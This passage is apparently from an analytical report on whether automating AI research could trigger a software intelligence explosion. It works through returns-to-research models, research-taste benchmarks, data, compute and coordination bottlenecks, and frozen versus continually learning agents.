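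That is good evidence that forgetting is manageable over two tasks. Other experiments have updated the weights over more rounds. In *Self-Evolving Agents through Privileged Retrospective Distillation* (2026), two Qwen models trained on their own experience for ten rounds. On ALFWorld, a simulated household, both ended far above their starting level, though some rounds made them worse. On a set of simulated science tasks, scores wavered at first and rose later. On questions that needed a search engine, scores barely changed, apparently because the models had little left to learn there. Ten rounds on one kind of task is far less than ninety days of varied research, and none of these models was near the size of the best commercial ones.

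Daily updates would also be risky, because a faulty one could spread to every agent overnight. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* recommends testing on unseen tasks, checking that old abilities still work, keeping separate copies of each version, and having a way to return to an earlier one. These checks add to the minimum length of the cycle. If a laboratory needs two days to test each update, it can release one every day only by testing several at once.

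### Whether a shortage of data would stop the process

Improving models from one generation to the next takes training data as well as time. In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Davidson considers the objection that AI would need millions of examples of every job, which would take years to collect. He replies that a laboratory with automated researchers would first look for a learning algorithm that needs as little data as a person does, and that a few months of recording people at work might then be enough.

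Davidson argues that a learning algorithm that researchers found inside a data centre could also work outside it, because training methods often transfer well to new tasks even though trained networks transfer badly. AlphaZero, a method from Google's DeepMind, trained networks to play both chess and Go, although a network that has learned chess cannot play Go. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was made for text and also works for images and sound. A laboratory could develop a learning method on some digital tasks, then test it on very different ones, such as a computer game or specialised accounting software.

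This answer assumes that AI can find the algorithm, which Patel doubts. Davidson accepts part of Patel's premise. He thinks that when AI first matches people at AI research, it will still need far more examples than they do and generalise worse, but will make up for this with speed, numbers and knowledge. Much of that knowledge comes from people, who have written millions of tutorials, answers and programs about the transformer. If AI invents a replacement, nobody will have written about it. Davidson calls the resulting loss of ability a "paradigm tax", and thinks AI might fall back below the human level for a while.

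A laboratory could put the old model's write-up of the discovery into the new model's training data. Davidson thinks this would help less than people expect, because today's models learned about the transformer from far more than a handful of papers. The agents would have to write many varied examples, which takes computing power, and training on text from models often works less well than training on text from people. So the next generation can inherit an algorithm's code exactly and still understand the algorithm poorly. This supports the sceptic's fourth premise, at least until someone finds a training method that needs less data.

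Davidson still expects progress to accelerate, because the handicap would slow every generation by roughly the same proportion. If all the research takes 1.5 times as long, the first generation needs 18 months of research instead of 12, and the intervals become 20, 14, 10 and 7.3 months, which is the original sequence one generation late. He also expects data of higher quality than people can supply to be harder to produce, but would be surprised if all of this made the process take more than twice as long. The argument fails if the handicap grows, which could happen if each new method is further from anything people have written about. A handicap that became 1.5 times worse with every generation would cancel the whole gain. No AI has yet invented a paradigm, so nobody can measure the handicap.

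Davidson's best reply to Patel is that a laboratory can score learning algorithms by giving each candidate ten examples of an unfamiliar task, measuring how much it learns, and repeating this on hundreds of tasks. Agents with frozen weights do well at this kind of search. But Jaffe and Sherburn found no inventions in TasteVal, and a method that learns from as little data as a person does would almost certainly have to be an invention.

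His argument also starts only when an AI company could do as much research with its AI alone as with its people alone, and he says a shortage of data might significantly delay that moment. There is plenty of data on writing code but very little on research taste, and training on one skill still improves others less than laboratories would like. Laboratories might have to record their researchers' screens or build practice tasks for most of the steps in AI research. Patel's objection to such skill-by-skill training has less force here, because a laboratory would have to do it for only one profession and already employs the people whose work it needs to record.

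## What the software intelligence explosion models require

Davidson's claim that a constant handicap delays an acceleration without preventing it comes from a simple model of technological progress. In the model, a laboratory's AI does all its research on a fixed stock of chips. Better software adds research labour, because the same chips can run more agents or cleverer ones. But the easier improvements get used up, so each new one takes more work. Progress accelerates if research labour grows faster than the work needed for each improvement.

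### The condition for acceleration

Let *S* be the level of software, measured by how much useful thinking a fixed set of chips can do, and let *E* be research effort. Software improves at the rate

d*S*/d*t* = *S*^(1 − *b*) × *E*

where *b* describes how quickly improvements get harder to find. If *b* were 0, a team of constant size would double *S* at regular intervals for ever. If *b* is above 0, the same team needs longer for each doubling than for the last.

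The equation also implies that *S*^*b* grows in proportion to all the effort spent so far. Doubling that total therefore multiplies *S* by 2^(1/*b*), so software doubles 1/*b* times. This number is the returns to research, *r*.

When AI does all the research, doubling *S* also doubles *E*. Replacing *E* with *S* in the equation and dividing by *S* gives the growth rate of software, *S*^(1 − *b*). This rate rises as software improves if *b* is below 1, or equivalently if *r* is above 1. Each doubling takes 2^(*b* − 1) times as long as the one before, which is 87% as long for *b* = 0.8 and 119% as long for *b* = 1.25. In the table, the first doubling takes 30 days in both cases.

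| Doubling of software | *b* = 0.8 (*r* = 1.25) | *b* = 1.25 (*r* = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 30 days | 30 days |
| 2nd | 26 days | 36 days |
| 3rd | 23 days | 42 days |
| 5th | 17 days | 60 days |
| 10th | 9 days | 143 days |

The doublings in the middle column never take more than about 232 days in total, so the equation predicts infinite progress by then. In reality, *r* must fall as software approaches the best that the chips can run, and the acceleration ends when *r* drops below 1. Progress in the right-hand column never accelerates, but the first six doublings still make software 64 times better in under ten months. A laboratory could therefore fail to meet the condition and still have a year of very fast progress.

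Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) point out in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* that the human population once behaved like the middle column. More people could farm more land and think of better ways to farm it. The population was about 200 million two thousand years ago, and its successive doublings took about 1,100, 660, 140, 60 and 40 years.

### Estimates of the returns to research

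We can estimate *r* while people still do the research by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the effort behind it has grown. Eth and Davidson's Forethought report collects estimates from several fields, most of them by Epoch AI.

| Field | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under fixed constraints) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
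| Reinforcement learning, by how little data it needs | 1.6 |
| Solving logical puzzles | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Eth and Davidson give most weight to image recognition, the field in the table closest to today's AI. Epoch measured effort there by the number of researchers, and its range for *r* is 0.8 to 2.4. The estimate in the last row is much rougher. The typical algorithm became about 28% more efficient each year, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year, a ratio of about four.

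These figures count only savings in computing power. Better software also gives models new abilities, and improvements in training combine with better fine-tuning and faster ways to run the finished model. Eth and Davidson allow up to a doubling of *r* for each of these and arrive at a best guess of 1 to 4. They then cut it to between 0.5 and 2, because chips became more plentiful over the same years and may explain some of the progress. Davidson and colleagues cite a central estimate of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. They put the chance that better software alone would make progress accelerate at about 50%, if nobody acts to slow it down.

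The values in both columns of the first table lie well within these ranges. The guessed adjustments also change the answer about as much as the data do, so measuring past progress more carefully would not settle the question by itself.

### Where frozen weights enter

Suppose frozen agents can do every research task, but it takes two of them to do the work of one agent that learns on the job. Research effort is then half as large at every level of software. In the case with *b* = 0.8, the first three doublings take 60, 52 and 45 days instead of 30, 26 and 23, and the whole series takes 464 days instead of 232, but each doubling still takes 87% as long as the last. Lower productivity alone is therefore a reason to expect a later or slower explosion, but not to rule one out.

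The argument is stronger if the handicap grows. As software advances, understanding why the last ten ideas failed may take longer, so an agent that starts afresh may lose more. With *b* = 0.8, each doubling of software takes 13% less time than the one before. If each doubling also made frozen agents 13% less productive relative to learning ones, the acceleration would disappear. Nobody has measured whether the handicap grows. In Qin's half-hour problems, only the weakest model finished with clearly better solutions when it kept its history, so the handicap may shrink as models improve, at least on short tasks.

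Acceleration can also fail because research needs something that only people supply. Suppose effort combines the agents' work with a fixed amount of human work *H*:

*E* = *S*^*a* × *H*^(1 − *a*)

where *a* is the weight of the agents' work. Progress now accelerates only if *a* is greater than *b*. With *b* = 0.8, agents need a weight above 80%. At 90%, each doubling takes 93% as long as the last, and at 70% it takes 107% as long.

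This formula lets agents make up for scarce human work by doing more of their own. If agents cannot do this, Amdahl's law applies, and any share of the work left to people eventually stops the acceleration. With 20% left to people, effort never rises above five times its original level. Once it reaches that level, each doubling takes 1.74 times as long as the last.

Frozen weights could therefore prevent an explosion if people have to supply the project memory, more agents cannot substitute for it, and the share of the work done by people stays fixed. If each new model took over some of that work, perhaps because agents had kept better records than their human predecessors, the limit would rise with every generation.

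### A threshold in benchmark points

The condition that *r* exceeds 1 applies to a laboratory that has automated everything. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, derive one that also works for a laboratory like today's. Better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and more effort produces better algorithms. For each step they use an elasticity, the percentage by which an output rises when an input rises by 1%. Progress sustains its own acceleration if

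*r* × (response of effort to capability) × (response of capability to algorithms) > 1

They set *r* at about 1, because the efficiency of algorithms has grown roughly threefold a year, and so have research staff and chips for experiments. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which doubling the computing power used for training adds about 4.5 points, and assume that doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds the same. To keep the loop going, those 4.5 points must then double research effort. This requires a gain of ln 2/4.5, or 0.154, per point, which is roughly 15% more effort. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

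Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain is about 9% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain in productivity, and ln(4)/16 is about 0.087 per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very probably too high, and that gains on individual tasks overstate the gain in research. They conclude that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining, but say the gain per point has been growing.

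The calculation is sensitive to its inputs. One estimate they list, which counts everything from training to the finished system, is that algorithms improve tenfold a year. If that is right and research inputs still grew threefold, *r* is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 0.073, just below their estimate of the actual gain. But OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used to run coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months. If total inputs are now growing fivefold a year and algorithms are improving only threefold, *r* is about 0.7 and the threshold rises to 0.225.

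An average since early 2025 can also miss a recent change. In the Slack polls, Anthropic's staff reported twice the gain with the company's most capable internal model as with Mythos 5. That doubling would pass the threshold if the two models are less than 4.5 points apart, but the polls are too weak to settle the question.

Feedback that is too weak to sustain itself can still speed up AI progress. In the simulations in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), it brought forward the dates when AI reached human-level and then superhuman ability, and it moved the superhuman date more. A short period in which feedback was strong enough to sustain itself could also leave a lasting lead.

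Cunningham and colleagues expect that AI will help with some parts of training much more than others, which could produce a temporary "growth spurt". For example, if training has two stages that use equal computing power and agents can improve only one, making that stage ten times as efficient makes training as a whole 1.8 times as efficient. Further improvements to that stage can never more than double the original overall efficiency. Their loop also needs only the abilities that help with AI research, so those abilities could improve faster while AI improved at its usual pace in fields such as medicine or business, as Reed expects.

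### The AI Futures Model

Kokotajlo's forecasts use the AI Futures Model, which he, Eli Lifland and colleagues released in December 2025. In this model, agents automate coding first. Extra coding labour then adds less and less, because experiments also need chips, and progress depends mainly on research taste, which multiplies the value of every experiment. A researcher with better taste than 99.9% of colleagues gets 3.7 times as much from the same experiments as the median researcher. AI's taste improves with effective computing power, which is the number of chips times software efficiency. Models replace the weakest human researchers first, so a company's average taste rises slowly until most researchers have handed their decisions to models, and then rises as fast as the models' taste does.

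Once coding is plentiful and the number of chips is fixed, effort (*E*) grows roughly in line with taste. If taste doubles *m* times for each doubling of software (*S*), *E* grows as *S*^*m*, and progress accelerates if *m* is above *b*. Forecasters call this acceleration a taste-only singularity. It does not require agents to learn on the job, because each new model gets better taste from training, as the models in TasteVal apparently did.

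The forecast therefore depends on how quickly taste improves, which until recently experts estimated by judgement. Lifland's parameters led to a taste-only singularity in 38% of simulations and Kokotajlo's in 51%. Kokotajlo's parameters imply that taste doubles about every 8 ECI points. Jaffe and Sherburn measured a faster rate, with the compute multiplier in TasteVal doubling every 4.6 points since GPT-5.2.

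Jaffe and Sherburn put that rate into the AI Futures Model, kept Kokotajlo's other parameters from August 2026 and ran 10,000 simulations. The share of simulations with a taste-only singularity rose from 51% to 88%. The median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028, and the chance of reaching it before 2030 rose from 46% to 69%. They call these results naive extrapolations and say they are not forecasts.

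Cunningham and colleagues' figure of 4.5 points per doubling of software roughly shows why the change is so large, although the AI Futures Model makes its own conversion. If taste doubles every 8 points, *m* is about 0.56, and progress accelerates only if *r* is above about 1.8. If taste doubles every 4.6 points, *m* is about 0.98, and *r* only has to be slightly above 1.

### Adding taste to the threshold

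Cunningham and colleagues leave research taste to future work. In their calibration, a better model helps only by making each AI researcher more productive, by an amount that depends on γ (gamma), which they estimate at 0.15 to 0.3. The gain in effort per ECI point is γ times the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers. If γ is 0.3, that share must be more than half for the gain to reach 0.154. If γ is 0.15, spending the whole budget on running AI researchers would give a gain of only 0.15.

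Jaffe and Sherburn add the effect of better-chosen experiments. If taste doubles every 4.6 points, each experiment becomes more valuable at a rate of ln 2/4.6, or 0.151 per point. The condition for self-sustaining progress becomes

γ × (share spent on AI researchers) + 0.151 × (share spent on experiments that AI directs) > 0.154

If AI does everything, the two shares add up to 1. Progress is then self-sustaining for almost any division of the budget as long as γ is above about 0.21, and most of the estimated range for γ is above that value.

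If a third of the money still goes to human researchers, both terms shrink. Progress is then self-sustaining only if γ is in the upper half of its range. If experiments also take more than about 30% of spending, progress is not self-sustaining for any γ in that range. Laboratories today are probably closer to this case. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that researchers' pay is about a third of the cost of training a model, and another that 90% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. A laboratory that spent a third of its budget on people, half on experiments and a sixth on AI researchers would reach at most 0.126 per point.

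### Testing the assumptions

Both exercises assume that taste will keep improving at the rate seen since GPT-5.2. The 95% interval for that rate is one doubling of the compute multiplier every 3.1 to 8.8 ECI points. Before GPT-5.2, the multiplier doubled only every 15.7 points. The table shows how large γ must be at each of these rates for progress to be self-sustaining in a fully automated laboratory.

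| Points for each doubling of taste | Source of the figure | γ required if half of spending goes to experiments | γ required if 80% does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | Fast end of the interval | 0.08 | Any γ is enough |
| 4.6 | Central estimate | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| 8.8 | Slow end of the interval | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| 15.7 | Rate before GPT-5.2 | 0.26 | 0.59 |

Estimates of γ go no higher than 0.3, so a laboratory that spent 80% of its budget on experiments would miss the condition at either of the two slower rates, even if it had no staff to pay. The rate could rise or fall. Progress so far came from adjusting and combining known methods, and it may slow if further gains require inventions. But taste may have improved only as a by-product of general training, so a laboratory that trained for it directly might improve it faster.

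The next assumption is that taste on a laboratory's real problems improves as fast per ECI point as it does on TasteVal, where each problem uses one chip and has a quick, reliable score. For the AI Futures Model, Jaffe and Sherburn also assume, without testing it, that AI models get better at choosing problems at the same rate. If these abilities improve more slowly, Jaffe and Sherburn's results are upper bounds.

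In the experiment without scores, the multipliers of Opus 5.0 and Opus 4.5 fell by similar proportions. This is weak evidence that unclear goals may reduce the multiplier by about the same proportion across models, since the comparison covers only two models and four tasks.

A lack of current project knowledge, which TasteVal does not test, could increasingly handicap frozen models. A researcher's sense of what will work comes partly from past experiments, and some of it goes out of date as methods change. A person updates it every week, whereas a frozen model's sense stays as it was when training ended. If software improves faster than the laboratory can shorten its training runs, each model will be used more on methods it never saw in training. Taste would then improve more slowly in practice than on a benchmark of fresh problems.

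Jaffe and Sherburn also have to assume for the threshold calculation that γ doesn't already include taste, but it may in part. Opus 5.0's compute multiplier rose when the model spent more time thinking, so spending more on running AI researchers also buys better-chosen experiments. Adding the two effects would then count some of the same gain twice.

The assumption of full automation matters most to the sceptic, because it means that people no longer contribute anything. If a laboratory still needs to spend a third of its budget on researchers who remember its projects, the result changes, even at the fast rate for taste.

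### Chips for experiments

Scarce computing power limits agents that learn on the job as much as frozen ones, except where experience helps them choose better experiments. We can add this limit to the earlier formula by replacing human work with a fixed stock of chips for experiments. If labour has a weight of one third, in line with the estimate of researchers' pay, progress accelerates only if *r* is above 3. Before allowing for fixed chips, Eth and Davidson put *r* between 1 and 4, and most of that range is below 3. Their own correction was milder, halving both ends of the range.

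Eth and Davidson give several reasons to think the limit is looser than this. More efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If training a model the size of GPT-3 takes half as much computing power, a laboratory can train twice as many with the same chips, as if its stock of chips had doubled. In the formula, this removes the limit from chips, so *r* again only has to be above 1. Small experiments can also predict the results of large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. Plentiful AI labour could also catch bugs before a run starts and stop unpromising experiments early, and laboratories could put more effort into improving prompts and harnesses, which takes few chips.

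More efficient algorithms let a laboratory run more experiments only if those experiments can stay the same size as its best models advance. If it has to test each idea close to the scale of its largest model, the efficiency gains go into improving that model and the number of tests stays the same. Cunningham and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models need larger experiments. They also cite Gundlach's finding that pre-training algorithms improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Researchers may have kept finding easy improvements because each new generation of data centres let them work at a scale nobody had tried. If so, easy improvements would run out if the number of chips were fixed.

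Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version, in which capability *C* depends on algorithms *A* and training computing power *T* as

*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

While *A* is below *T*, better algorithms make models more capable. Once *A* reaches *T*, further improvements add nothing until the laboratory gets more chips, however good its researchers are. Real progress probably falls between this and the usual assumption that algorithms are equally useful at every scale.

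Laboratories keep buying more chips, so this is an objection to an explosion from software alone. Davidson and colleagues also consider AI that designs better chips, and robots that build the factories to make them. They think each is more likely than software to produce accelerating progress by itself, with a chance of about 65% for chip design and 80% for chip production. Both need factories and customers as well as research, and would take longer to have an effect.

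### Coordinating many researchers

Conventional models assume that a laboratory can always use more researchers. They may allow for duplicated work, so that doubling the staff less than doubles the pace, but each further doubling still raises the pace by the same proportion. Taken literally, these models imply that enough engineers could double a factory's productivity in ten minutes. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that useful effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for dividing up their work and combining the results. Historically, researchers were usually scarcer, but if AI multiplies them by thousands, coordination may become the limit.

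Suppose the most effort a laboratory can use at one time grows as *S*^*q*. With *b* = 0.8, this limit makes no difference if *q* is 1 or more, because the tools for coordinating agents improve at least as fast as the supply of agents. If *q* is 0.9 and the limit is already holding back progress, software still accelerates, but each doubling takes 93% as long as the last instead of 87%. If *q* is 0.8, every doubling takes the same time, so research may be much faster than it is today but does not keep accelerating. Past data on software and effort can rule out an explosion if they show that *b* is too high, but they cannot establish that *q* is high enough for one.

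Part of the problem is that some work has to happen in order. Each step of a training run uses the result of the step before, so more chips let a laboratory do more runs at once but don't necessarily shorten each one. The rest of the problem is getting agents to try different things and learn from one another. Gao's team of nine agents needed about half as many experiments as a single agent to reach the same result. This shows that a small team can gain a great deal, but it is little evidence of how much 30,000 agents would gain.

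Frozen agents have one advantage in working together, because new copies start with the same weights, can share contexts, code and logs, and need no training to join a project. Trammell thinks the switch from people to agents could bring a large one-time increase in how many researchers can usefully work together. But identical copies make the same mistakes. He suggests a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr, and he expects fine-tuning and continual learning to eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones. Learning on the job could therefore raise the number of agents that can usefully work together, although a laboratory would then have to combine what its agents had separately learned, which Patel expects to be difficult.

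To measure the ceiling on how many agents can usefully work in parallel, Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as speeding up NanoGPT training, for a fixed time. Experimenters could see the group size at which extra agents mostly repeat one another's work, and then test whether better coordination tools raise it.
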